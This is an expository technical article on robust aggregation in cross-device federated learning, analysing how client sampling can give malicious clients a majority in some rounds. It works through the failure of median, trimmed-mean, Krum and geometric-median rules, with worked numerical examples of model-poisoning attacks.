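# Robust aggregation when only a few clients are sampled each round in cross-device federated learning

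## Federated learning on many devices and what robust aggregation promises

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Each owner's phone, tablet or computing centre, called a client, computes a change to the model from its own data and sends only that change to a central server, which combines the changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues coined the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). According to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), by 2019 Google was using the method for its Gboard keyboard and Apple for its QuickType keyboard and the "Hey Siri" voice classifier.

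The server has no access to the clients' data, so it cannot recompute a client's contribution to check it, and a phone with malware on it can return any numbers. Research on robust aggregation tries to limit the harm by replacing the server's average with a statistic that bad contributions distort less, such as a median. Most of these replacements work only while honest contributions outnumber bad ones. On a network of phones, though, the server receives contributions from only a small sample of clients at a time, and bad clients can be a majority of the sample even when they are a minority of the population.

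### One round of federated averaging

Let N be the number of clients in all, M the number of malicious ones, and q = M/N their share. A malicious client, or "Byzantine" client in the literature, may send anything and may collude with the others. The standard training algorithm, federated averaging, repeats a cycle called a round T times:

1. The server samples n clients from those that are eligible. A phone typically has to be idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
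2. The server sends them the current model x, a long vector of parameters.
3. Each client improves the model on its own data. It picks a few random examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the error on those examples grows fastest), takes a small step the opposite way, and does this K times.
4. Each client subtracts the model it received from the model it now has. The difference, uᵢ, is its update, and it goes to the server.
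5. The server averages the n updates and adds the average, times a step size, to x.

In the original version, clients returned whole models and the server gave more weight to clients with more examples. Sending differences gives the same result when the server's step size is one. Clients take K local steps because phones have plenty of processing power but slow connections. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with a method that communicates after every gradient.

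How well robust aggregation works depends largely on how much honest clients' updates differ. They differ because of gradient noise and heterogeneity. Gradient noise arises because each client computes its gradient on a few random examples, so the result varies around the gradient for its full data. Analyses usually assume that the mean squared deviation is at most σ². Heterogeneity arises because people type and photograph different things, so clients' gradients would differ even without noise. If ∇fᵢ is client i's full gradient and ∇F is the average of these gradients over honest clients, analyses usually assume that the average of ‖∇fᵢ − ∇F‖² over honest clients is at most ζ².

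More computation on each client reduces the noise in its update, but not the differences between clients' data, such as when one client's owner writes in an unusual dialect. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that an update is roughly an average of K noisy gradients, which cuts the noise to about σ²/K if the steps are small enough.

### Phones and institutions

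Federated learning comes in two forms that use the same algorithm but differ in most other ways. Cross-silo training joins a few organisations, such as hospitals or banks, while cross-device training joins consumer devices. The figures below are typical values from Avent and colleagues, except for the cross-silo clients-per-round entry, which follows the more recent description in *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026).

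| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in all (N) | 2 to 100 | 1 million to 10 billion |
| Clients per round (n) | all | 50 to 5,000 |
| Availability | almost always | a fraction at any time, often varying with the hour |
| How often one client takes part | up to every round | probably once in a training run |
| Can the server address a given client? | yes | no |

The boundary between cross-device and cross-silo training is loose. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, start cross-device training at thousands of clients, and Mouri and colleagues let cross-silo training run to hundreds. The more important difference is how often each client takes part. With ten million phones, 1,000 sampled per round and 2,000 rounds, the average phone takes part 0.2 times over the whole of training. Its participation probability p, the chance of taking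 part in a given round, is one in ten thousand. The server also can't call back specific clients at will. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) notes that it has only limited control over the sampling process, since the phones' availability depends on their owners' habits. McMahan and colleagues gave the example of American and British English speakers, whose phones are likely to be charging at different times.

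Most robust rules come from work on the other setting. In the papers that introduced three of the best-known ones, every machine reports in every round. Allouah and colleagues noted in 2024 that most earlier work made this assumption, and Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, found that most methods still did. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) states that every existing method with provable robustness needs full or nearly full participation, or extra assumptions.

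*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) is a partial exception. Its method samples devices in each round, and the paper proves that training converges with high probability when fewer than half of all devices are corrupt. But the proof covers only least-squares regression, and it assumes that all devices draw from the same data distribution and that each round samples enough devices.

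### What one client can do to an average

Suppose five clients each send the server an update with a single coordinate. Four are honest and send 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.1, which average 1.025. An attacker controls the fifth and wants the average of all five to be −10. The five updates must then add up to −50, and the honest ones add up to 4.1, so the attacker sends −54.1.

The same attack works for values other than −10. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that one malicious client among n can make the average equal any vector U by sending nU minus the sum of the other updates. A similar attack works on any weighted sum with fixed weights, unless the malicious client's weight is zero. To produce U exactly, the attacker must know the other updates, and Blanchard and colleagues assume it does. An attacker without that knowledge can still send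 a huge vector and shift the average by 1/n of it.

An attacker can use untargeted poisoning to lower the model's accuracy on all inputs, or targeted poisoning to change its behaviour only on particular inputs, which is harder to notice. The best-known form of targeted poisoning is the backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour whenever an input has some chosen feature. Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish semantic backdoors, where the feature occurs naturally (cars photographed against a striped background), from artificial ones, where the attacker has to add it to the input (a small letter F in the corner of a picture). Attacks also differ in how they are carried out. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training examples and lets the client compute its update as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly, as the fifth client did above, and so has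 more control over it.

### Four rules to replace the average

A robust aggregation rule takes the n updates of a round and returns one vector. Many rules also need b, the number of malicious updates the operator wants to tolerate, with b below n/2. The operator chooses b without knowing m, the number of malicious updates that actually arrive, which changes from round to round.

The coordinate-wise median sorts the n values that the clients sent for each coordinate of the model and takes the middle one. In the example, the sorted values are −54.1, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the server gets 1.0.

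To compute the trimmed mean, the server also sorts the values in each coordinate, then discards the b largest and b smallest and averages the rest. With b = 1 it drops −54.1 and 1.2, and the average of the other three is about 0.97. It discards an honest value along with the malicious one because it does not know which end the attack will come from. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both rules for gradient descent in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*.

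Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, compares whole vectors. It scores each update by summing the squared distances to the n − b − 2 other updates closest to it, and the server uses the update with the lowest score unchanged. In the example, each score counts two neighbours. The update 1.1 scores 0.02, the next best scores 0.05, and −54.1 scores over 6,000, so Krum returns 1.1. The score has to be limited to near neighbours. If it included the distances to all updates, a group of colluding clients could send vectors remote enough to drag the centre of the whole set away from the honest updates, and another colluder could send a vector at that centre and have it selected. The original proof requires n > 2b + 2.

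The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The distances are not squared, so a distant update has no more influence than a near one. No formula gives the point directly. Weiszfeld's classical procedure starts from a guess, averages the updates with weights inversely proportional to their distance from the guess, and repeats with the result as the new guess. Pillutla and colleagues use a numerically stable variant. Each pass needs only a weighted average, so the method can run under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only sums to the server. With a single coordinate, the geometric median is the ordinary median, which is again 1.0 here.

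### The guarantee

All four answers lie close to the honest average of 1.025, but one example proves little. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, gave a definition that covers all of these rules and makes "close" precise. In the notation used here, a rule A is (n, b, κ)-robust if, for any n updates and for every subset S of n − b of them,

‖A(u₁, …, uₙ) − ū‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ ‖uᵢ − ū‖²,

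where ū is the average of the updates in S and the sum runs over S. In words: the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is at most κ times the spread (the variance) of the honest updates, provided that at most b of the n updates are bad. The inequality has to hold for every subset because the server has no idea which n − b clients are the honest ones.

In the example the honest spread is about 0.022. The plain average misses by 11.025, or about 122 when squared, and the attacker can enlarge the miss at will without touching the right-hand side. No value of κ is therefore large enough for the average. The four rules do have finite values, which Allouah and colleagues worked out (for Krum, in a slightly altered form that needs only n > 2b). With r = b/(n − 2b), their formulas give:

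| Rule | Proved κ | n = 100, b = 10 | n = 100, b = 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 0.84 | 3,749 |
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 6.75 | 153 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 5.06 | 2,601 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + r)² | 5.06 | 2,601 |
| Lower limit for any rule | r | 0.125 | 24.5 |

These are worst-case upper bounds, so they are a poor guide to which rule does best in a particular case. They do show that a rule set to tolerate nearly half of the updates still has a guarantee, though it may be too loose to be of much use.

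The bottom row comes from a short argument that also explains why half is the limit. Suppose n − b clients send 0 and b clients send 1. If the clients that sent 0 are the honest ones, their spread is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0. But the honest group could instead consist of all b clients that sent 1 and n − 2b of those that sent 0. Its average is then b/(n − b), and dividing the squared error of the output 0 by the group's spread gives b/(n − 2b). No rule can have a smaller κ. If b is at least half of n, the honest clients could all have sent 1, and the rule would have to return both 0 and 1 for the same inputs.

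The main proposal in *Fixing by Mixing*, nearest-neighbour mixing, can remove some of the looseness. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − b updates nearest to it (itself included) before applying the rule. The rule's κ after mixing is at most 8b(κ + 1)/(n − b), where the κ in the formula is its value without mixing. For Krum with one bad update in a hundred, the proved value falls from about 6.1 to 0.57. With ten in a hundred, the constants are large enough that the bound is no better than without mixing.

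Heterogeneity weakens the guarantee by increasing the spread. When every client takes part in every round and computes full gradients, Allouah and colleagues show that robust gradient descent reaches a model whose squared gradient on the honest clients' data is at most 4κζ² plus a term that shrinks as 1/T. (A gradient of zero would mean that training had nothing left to correct.) Longer training reduces only the second term. Better aggregation rules can lower the first, but no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of (b/n)ζ², because an honest client with unusual data and a malicious client posing as one can send the same update.

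Gradient noise also widens the spread of honest clients' updates, and attackers can hide a small bias within that spread, in the same direction every round. The common defense is client momentum, a running average of each client's gradients, which requires the same client to participate in multiple rounds.

The guarantee also protects against untargeted poisoning better than against backdoors. It limits how far the output can be from the honest average, regardless of direction. An attacker needs a large error to ruin the model, but a backdoor that changes its response to a few rare inputs may need only an error well below the limit of κ times the spread.

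### A promise about one round

Both n and b in the definition count updates that have arrived at the server, and the definition does not involve N or M. With full participation this distinction doesn't matter, because the clients in the round are the whole population. If 10 of 100 hospitals are malicious, then 10 of the 100 updates come from malicious clients in every round. Under sampling, the malicious fraction in a round can differ from the fraction in the population. Suppose a server samples 10 phones from a population in which 10% are malicious and sets b to 4, the highest possible value. If five of the ten phones are malicious, the guarantee does not hold for that round, even though 90% of the population is honest.

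Otsuka and colleagues observe that once malicious clients are the majority of a sample, a rule that uses only that sample's updates no longer approximates the honest average well, so a cleverer rule of this kind would not help. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, similarly point out that the conditions behind the guarantees apply to the clients taking part in each round, not to the global population. They caution that when a round breaks these conditions, the proof no longer covers it, but the model does not necessarily suffer. The effect depends on the rule, what the attackers send, how the honest updates are distributed and the state of the model at that moment. The difference between a round's participants and the global population can even help the server, since malicious clients that stay out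 of a round do no harm in it.

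## How often a random sample contains too many malicious clients

Suppose the server picks n clients uniformly at random from all N, and never picks the same client twice in one round. Every set of n clients is then equally likely, so the chance of getting exactly k malicious ones is a matter of counting. Write C(a, k) for the number of ways to choose k items out of a. There are C(N, n) possible samples. A sample with k malicious clients combines k of the M malicious clients with n − k of the N − M honest ones, so

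P(m = k) = C(M, k) · C(N − M, n − k) / C(N, n).

The number of malicious clients in a random sample follows a hypergeometric distribution. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) applies this distribution to 100 clients, 5 of them malicious, with 20 sampled per round. About 68% of rounds then include at least one malicious client, but none can have a malicious majority because only five clients are malicious.

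With millions of phones the formula simplifies. Drawing a few phones barely changes the malicious share among the rest, so each draw is malicious with probability q whatever the earlier draws were. The number of malicious clients then approximately follows the binomial distribution:

P(m = k) ≈ C(n, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

In a sample of ten from a large population with q = 20%, the chance of exactly five malicious clients is 2.64%. The chance is 0.55% for six, 0.08% for seven, and under 0.01% for eight or more. At least half of the sample is therefore malicious in about 3.3% of rounds. These count as malicious-majority rounds, including ties, because the guarantee already fails at exactly half.

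### From one round to a whole training run

A 3.3% risk in each round becomes a large risk over the hundreds or thousands of rounds that training takes. Allouah and colleagues first consider the smallest possible sample, one client per round. The server avoids malicious clients throughout training only if it picks an honest client in all T rounds, which has probability (1 − q)ᵀ. Even if just 1% of clients are malicious (q = 0.01), the chance of picking only honest clients for 500 rounds is about 0.7%.

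The same reasoning works for any sample size. Let P be the chance that one round is bad, by whatever definition of "bad" is relevant. If the server draws a fresh random sample each time, the rounds are independent, all T of them are good with probability (1 − P)ᵀ, and at least one is bad with probability

1 − (1 − P)ᵀ.

Each additional round multiplies the chance of avoiding a majority round by 1 − P, so that chance decays exponentially with the number of rounds. Otsuka and colleagues write that the probability of meeting a majority round grows exponentially, which is imprecise because the exponential change is the decay in the chance of avoiding one. While P·T is small, the risk for the run is close to P·T, so doubling the length of training roughly doubles the risk.

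For q = 20%, a large population and T = 500, the binomial formula gives:

| Clients per round (n) | Chance of a malicious majority in one round | Average wait for one | Chance of at least one in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3% | 30 rounds | over 99.9999% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 385 rounds | 73% |
| 30 | 0.023% | 4,300 rounds | 11% |
| 40 | 0.0022% | 46,000 rounds | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.00021% | 480,000 rounds | 0.1% |

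With ten clients per round, the run will have about 16 malicious-majority rounds on average, and with 50 it will probably have none. Adding ten clients to the sample reduces the risk per round by a factor of 10 to 13. Allouah and colleagues prove that the risk falls exponentially in n whenever q is below one half, and use this to derive a formula for a safe sample size.

The risks in the table depend heavily on its two fixed inputs, the number of rounds and the malicious share of the population. At n = 30, extending training from 500 rounds to 2,000 raises the risk from 11% to 37%. The malicious share matters even more. If 40% of the population were malicious instead of 20%, a sample of 50 would have a malicious majority in about 10% of rounds, and it would be almost impossible to train for any useful length of time without such a round.

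Because a tie is enough to void the guarantee, the risk also does not fall steadily as n grows. At q = 20%, it is 2.0% per round for nine clients, 3.3% for ten and 1.2% for eleven. Five malicious clients void the guarantee in a sample of nine or ten, so adding a tenth client only makes it more likely that the sample contains five. In a sample of eleven, it takes six malicious clients to void the guarantee.

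### The threshold that matters is b

The guarantee no longer applies once m exceeds b, and b can be far below n/2, the number of malicious clients that has defined a "bad" sample so far. The operator therefore needs to know how often m exceeds b.

Suppose 1% of clients are malicious and each round samples n = 100 clients, so the average round has one malicious client. The chance that at least half the sample is malicious is about 6 × 10⁻⁷² per round, which is negligible. An operator might reasonably choose to tolerate b = 5 malicious clients, five times the average. The sample would still contain six or more in about 0.053% of rounds, and the chance that this happens at least once in 500 rounds is 23%.

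The next table shows how quickly that figure changes with b. A higher b also increases κ, which loosens the guarantee.

| b | Chance that m exceeds b in one round | Chance of at least one such round in 500 | Proved κ, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8% | 99.99% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34% | 82% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.053% | 23% | 0.35 |
| 6 | 0.0071% | 3.5% | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.0008% | 0.4% | 0.53 |

Raising b from 5 to 7 increases κ by half and cuts the risk by a factor of more than 50, but the operator has to know q. If 2% of clients are malicious rather than 1%, the chance that at least one round includes more than 7 malicious clients is 37%, not 0.4%. Setting b close to n/2 would also protect against underestimating q, but only with a very loose guarantee.

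*Robust Quantity-Aware Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2022) describes the same dilemma. A fixed b that is too high for a given round makes the rule discard honest updates, and one that is too low can let malicious updates into the result. The paper also distinguishes two settings for testing a defence. In the fixed-ratio setting, every round contains the same number of malicious clients, n·M/N rounded up. In the dynamic-ratio setting, only M is fixed, and the number of malicious clients in each round varies at random. The paper treats the fixed-ratio setting as an upper limit on how well a defence can filter, and the dynamic-ratio setting as closer to real federated learning.

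In the example above, a fixed ratio would put exactly one malicious client in every round, so a rule with b = 5 would never exceed its limit, however many rounds were run. Fixed-ratio experiments therefore cannot measure failures caused by sampling too many malicious clients.

The risk depends heavily on the exact threshold, as an error in *FedVal* (2023) shows. The paper considers samples of 30 clients from a population that is 10% malicious, and a defence that holds as long as no more than 40% of a round is malicious. The defence can therefore tolerate 12 malicious clients, and it is at risk only in rounds with 13 or more. But the paper counts every round with nine or more (30%), which gives a risk of 0.2% per round and 64% over 500 rounds. Counting from 13 gives 0.0002% per round and about 0.1% over 500 rounds.

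### Why the size of the population hardly matters

The binomial formula does not contain N, which may seem odd, since one might expect two million malicious phones to be more dangerous than 30. For a fixed q and n they are, but only slightly. Here is the exact hypergeometric risk of a malicious majority for n = 30 and q = 20%:

| Population (N) | Malicious (M) | Chance in one round | Chance of at least one in 500 rounds |
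|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 30 | 0.0026% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.018% | 8.6% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.0226% | 10.7% |
| Unlimited (binomial) | | 0.0231% | 10.9% |

In a small population, drawing a malicious client noticeably lowers the share of malicious clients among those left. Suppose the server has drawn 29 of 150 clients and 14 of them were malicious. Of the 121 clients left, 16 are malicious, so the chance that the last draw completes a majority is 13%, down from a 20% chance of drawing a malicious client on the first draw. With ten million phones, the chance on the last draw is 19.9999%. Once N is in the tens of thousands, population size has almost no effect, and increasing it to a billion phones changes the risk by about a fortieth of its value.

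Allouah and colleagues cite a general result that the binomial and hypergeometric probabilities of such an event differ by at most (n − 1)/(N − 1). This bound is about 0.0003 percentage points for 30 clients out of ten million, but 19 percentage points for 30 out of 150, which is too loose to be useful, so one has to use the exact hypergeometric formula there. The binomial approximation overestimates the probability of too many malicious clients in all the cases in the table.

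The fraction of the population sampled each round is a poor guide to safety. A server that samples 0.001% of ten million clients gets 100 of them, which is far safer at the same q than the ten it would get by sampling 10% of 100 clients. Small test populations also make a defence look safer than it would be in deployment. Allouah and colleagues ran one experiment with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious. In each round, a sample of 30 from that population is about a ninth as likely to contain too many malicious clients as a sample of 30 from a large network of phones with the same malicious share.

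### Rounds of varying size

The server often does not control n exactly because phones drop out or lose their connection. Some analyses model this by letting each client join a round independently with probability p, so the number of participants is random, with an average of N·p. Malicious and honest clients join with the same probability in this model, an assumption that real attackers can break.

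Maric and Abbas derive the risk for this case. If k clients join, every set of k clients is equally likely, so the number of malicious ones again follows the hypergeometric distribution. The overall risk is the average of the risks for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, weighted by the probability of each round size. Empty rounds do not count, since they have no malicious share.

The malicious share varies more in smaller rounds. For a round of k clients, its variance is roughly q(1 − q)/k. If 15% of the population is malicious, the share in a round of 20 typically differs from 15% by about 8 percentage points, and in a round of four by about 18. However, Maric and Abbas point out that lower participation does not always mean more risk.

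Their example has 200 clients, 30 of them malicious, and an aggregation rule that fails when at least a third of a round is malicious. The exact risk for each small round size is:

| Clients in the round | Malicious clients needed | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 1 | 28% |
| 3 | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 2 | 16% |
| 6 | 2 | 22% |
| 7 | 3 | 7% |

As the sample grows, the risk of a bad round rises while the number of malicious clients needed to cause one stays the same, then drops when that number increases by one. A round of three clients is much riskier than a round of one, which is bad only if its only client is malicious.

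Averaging over round sizes removes the zigzag, but the risk still rises and then falls as p decreases. When everyone participates, the risk is zero, since the malicious share is exactly 15%. At p = 0.03, with six clients in an average round, the formula gives about 16%. At p = 0.02 it gives 21%, and Maric and Abbas obtained the same figure from a simulation with 50,000 trials. (In their text, they also give 21% for p = 0.03, which does not agree with their own formula.) The risk reaches about 24% at p = 0.01, then falls to 21% at p = 0.005 and 16% at p = 0.001. It approaches 15% as p goes to zero, because nearly every non-empty round then has a single participant.

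Tiny rounds are still a bad choice, because a 15% chance that the attacker controls a round is far too high. The hump lies entirely in a range that no sensible operator would choose, but it matters to anyone who compares two participation rates by a rule of thumb instead of computing the risk. The simulation's agreement with the formula confirms only the algebra, since both assume that clients join independently.

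Otsuka and colleagues use the same sampling model in their experiments, with 25 clients, of which five are malicious. At a participation rate of p = 0.5, about one round in 490 is at least half malicious. At p = 0.1, an average round has two or three participants, and about one non-empty round in five is at least half malicious. This fits their results, in which the first malicious-majority round came during the first pass over the training data at p = 0.1 and during the third at p = 0.5.

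### Assuming a limit for every sample

A proof can avoid these calculations by assuming that no round's sample contains too many malicious clients. *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional SGD with Local Iterations on Heterogeneous Data* (Data and Diggavi, 2021) gives one of the first convergence proofs to combine malicious clients, several local steps and client sampling. The proof assumes that malicious clients make up less than a third of the sample in every round.

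The figure of a third comes from their aggregation method, which works only if at least two thirds of the updates are honest and lie reasonably close together. The server finds the direction in which the updates spread out most and reduces the weight of those that lie far out along it. It repeats this until the remaining spread is small, then takes the weighted average. An earlier version of the work, *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (Data and Diggavi, 2020), used a different filter and required fewer than a quarter of the sampled clients to be malicious.

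The theorem allows the server to select any subset of clients, so random sampling can't be assumed to keep the malicious share down. If the selection is arbitrary, the limit is certain to hold only when the entire population contains fewer than n/3 malicious clients. If a server samples 10,000 out of ten million phones, at most 3,333 phones in the population can be malicious, or 0.03%. Data and Diggavi acknowledge this worst case but consider it unrealistic, because attackers don't control factors such as network connections and can't expect the server to select all of them every time.

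That is a fair answer to the worst case, but it does not justify the assumption, which also fails in much milder cases. Ten malicious clients in a sample of 30 are enough to break it. With q = 20%, at least a third of the sample is malicious in 12% of rounds for n = 10, in 6% for n = 30 and in 1.4% for n = 50. At each of these sample sizes, the assumption is almost certain to fail at least once in 500 rounds. At n = 100, it still fails in 31% of such runs. The experiment in the 2021 paper did not test this risk, because all 200 clients reported to the server and 25 of them were malicious, a constant 12.5%.

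Allouah and colleagues object that the limit "need not be true in general", and Otsuka and colleagues say that over many rounds it fails with high probability. The probability of failure depends on n and q. Data and Diggavi give an example with ten million phones, one million of them malicious, and 10,000 sampled per round. They calculate a failure probability below 10⁻⁷ over a million rounds. This figure covers failures caused by gradient noise and assumes the limit on malicious clients holds. That assumption is safe at this scale, because the chance that a third of a random sample is malicious is below 10⁻⁸⁷⁰. But few deployments sample that many phones. With the same 10% of malicious clients, the limit fails in about 0.2% of 500-round runs when 50 phones are sampled per round, and in about 20% when 30 are sampled.

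## How aggregation rules fail in a small or outnumbered round

Some aggregation rules can return a harmful value once m exceeds b. Others cannot until malicious clients make up half of the sample, and even then the attackers may do little damage if they don't coordinate.

### Seven clients and one attacker too many

Take a round with n = 7, updates of a single coordinate, and a server that has set b = 2. Five honest clients send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and two malicious ones both send −10. Now suppose the attacker also controls the client that sent 1.4, and then the one that sent 1.1, and makes them send −10 as well. The results are:

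| | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the honest updates | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Plain average of all seven | −2.13 | −3.76 | −5.34 |
| Median (and geometric median) | 0.9 | 0.7 | −10 |
| Trimmed mean, b = 2 | 0.87 | −2.80 | −6.43 |
| Krum, b = 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −10 |

The median is the fourth of the seven sorted values. With three attackers at the bottom, it is the lowest honest value. As long as honest clients are the majority, attackers can push the median to the edge of the honest range but not beyond it. If four of the seven clients are attackers, the median is −10. In a round with an even number of clients, attackers need to be only half of them to push the median outside the honest range. With four honest clients (0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1) and four attackers at −10, the two middle values are −10 and 0.7, so the median is −4.65, and the attackers can lower it as far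 as they like by sending a more negative number.

The trimmed mean fails with one fewer attacker. The server discards the two lowest and two highest values, so when three clients send −10, one of those values remains and gets a third of the weight. If they sent −1,000 instead, the result would be about −333. With four attackers, the trimmed mean is worse than the plain average because trimming the top removes two of the three honest values.

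Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its n − b − 2 = 3 nearest neighbours, and selects the update with the lowest score. When m = 3, an update at −10 has two neighbours at distance zero, but its third is at 0.7, which adds about 114 to its score. The honest update 0.9 scores only 0.09. When m = 4, every update at −10 has three neighbours at distance zero and scores zero. Honest updates practically never coincide, so they almost always score higher, and Krum selects an update at −10.

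Three attackers can still bias Krum by staying closer to the honest updates. If all three send 0.41, their score is 0.084 and Krum returns 0.41, which is lower than any honest update. If they sent values much further away, Krum would return 0.9 again.

A high b makes Krum easier to attack. With b = 3 in the same round, the score counts only two neighbours, so three attackers at −10 each have a score of zero. Krum then returns −10 even though four of the seven clients are honest and m does not exceed b. Blanchard and colleagues rule this out by requiring n ≥ 2b + 3, which ensures that at least one of the neighbours counted for any update is honest. An eighth client would stop this particular attack, but their proof needs a ninth because it must also cover honest updates that have all b malicious ones among their neighbours. The altered version of Krum mentioned earlier counts one more neighbour,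 so it needs only n > 2b.

In one dimension the geometric median is the ordinary median, but in higher dimensions a minority of attackers can pull it outside the honest group. It is the point where the updates balance, as if each pulled the result towards itself with the same force. If more than half of the updates sit at one point, the rest can't pull the result away from it. Otherwise a minority can move it, though not without limit. Suppose half of the honest clients send (0, 1), the other half send (0, −1), and the attackers all send a huge vector along the first coordinate. With four honest clients and two attackers, the geometric median is at about (0.58, 0). With 50 honest clients and 49 attackers it is at about (4.9, 0), whereas the coordinate-wise median stays at (0, 0).

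### The limit at one half

The limit of one half applies to every aggregation rule. Suppose eight updates arrive: 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the same four numbers with 11 subtracted from each. If the first four are honest, the correct average is about 0.93, and if the other four are honest, it is about −10.08. The server receives the same eight numbers either way, so the rule's output must be at least 5.5 away from the correct average in one of the two cases. Attackers can increase this error by subtracting more. The two groups have the same shape, so the server can't use shape to identify the attackers. When malicious clients outnumber honest ones, a rule that selects the larger group selects the attackers' updates. Selecting the smaller group instead would fail in ordinary rounds, where most clients are honest.

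An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted observations that can push its estimate to infinity. According to *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017), the mean has the worst possible breakdown point, since one bad value is enough, while the median's is one half. A rule that always returned zero would never break down, so the theory considers only rules whose output shifts by the same amount as the inputs when all the inputs shift equally. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* notes that corrupting (n + 1)/2 of the n observations, rounded down, is enough to break down any such rule. That is four clients in a round of seven or eight.

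The argument applies only to servers that have nothing but the current round's updates. Past updates or trusted data could break the symmetry.

Breakdown describes the worst case, and actual attackers may do much less damage. If the four attackers in the round of seven send −10, −3, 12 and 40 instead of agreeing on one number, the median is 0.9, the trimmed mean is 0.87 and Krum returns 0.7. All three are good answers, even though no guarantee applies in this round. Davies and Gather note in *Breakdown and groups* that if a few observations lie very close to a straight line, it may be possible to find them even when 99% of the data are noise. An outnumbered honest group can therefore sometimes be recovered, but only if the attackers don't imitate it.

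What the attackers send also affects how long the damage lasts. Later honest rounds can correct a small change to the model, but a very large vector, or one chosen to return the model to its untrained state, can undo many rounds of training at once.

### Honest clients with different data

Small samples also cause errors in rounds with an honest majority. The robustness guarantee bounds the distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest clients in the sample, but that average can be far from the population average. If clients' gradients have variance ζ² around the population average, the average of n randomly chosen honest clients has mean squared error ζ²/n. The error falls below ζ²/n when the sample is a large part of the population, and reaches zero when every client is sampled, but this reduction is negligible when a few clients are sampled from millions of phones.

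Suppose one coordinate of the model matters only for a dialect that 10% of clients write in. Their gradients in that coordinate are 10 and everyone else's are 0, so the population average is 1 and ζ² is 9. With ten clients per round, the mean squared error is 0.9, so the round's average is typically off by about 0.95, almost as much as the population average itself. About 35% of these rounds contain no dialect writers. With 100 clients per round, the typical error is 0.3.

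With plain averaging, these errors largely cancel over time, because some rounds have too many dialect writers and others too few. In Allouah and colleagues' convergence bound for sampled clients, the sampling error term shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nT). Robust rules add an error that does not cancel. In the dialect example, the median of ten clients is 0 in 99.8% of rounds and the trimmed mean with b = 2 is 0 in 93%, even though no client is malicious. Both rules treat the dialect writers as outliers, so the model hardly learns the dialect however long training lasts.

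*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a starker example, in which an odd number of clients hold +1 and −1 alternately. Their average is close to 0, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return +1 or −1. To test the effect, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi trained a model on images of handwritten digits with 20 honest clients holding different digits, some much rarer than others. In a second test, 5 of 25 clients were malicious and all copied the same honest client, which the paper calls a mimic attack. No filter can detect the copies, since they are genuine updates, but they give that client's data too much weight. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, with and without bucketing, the paper's proposed remedy.

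| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |

Without bucketing, all three robust rules did worse than the plain average in both tests. When all clients had similar data, the rules came within three percentage points of the average. Every client took part in every round, so sampling error did not affect these results.

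Krum is also weakened by returning only one client's update. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a near-even split. If 49 of 100 clients send 1 and 51 send 0, Krum returns 0, although the honest average is close to one half. The paper proves that Krum's κ lies between 1.2 and 6.6 for n = 100 and b = 10. It also gives the first proof that MultiKrum, a common variant that averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, is robust. For the version that averages n − b updates, κ lies between 0.5 and 2.6 for the same n and b.

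### Averaging before aggregation

Bucketing reduces the spread of the updates before the server applies its rule. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of s, averages each bucket and runs the rule on the averages. In the dialect example, a bucket containing one dialect writer and one other client averages 5, which dilutes the unusual update without discarding it. In general, the spread among honest averages falls by a factor of s. But a single attacker can corrupt the average of a whole bucket, so the malicious share of the averages can rise by up to the same factor. Karimireddy and colleagues found that s = 2 was usually enough.

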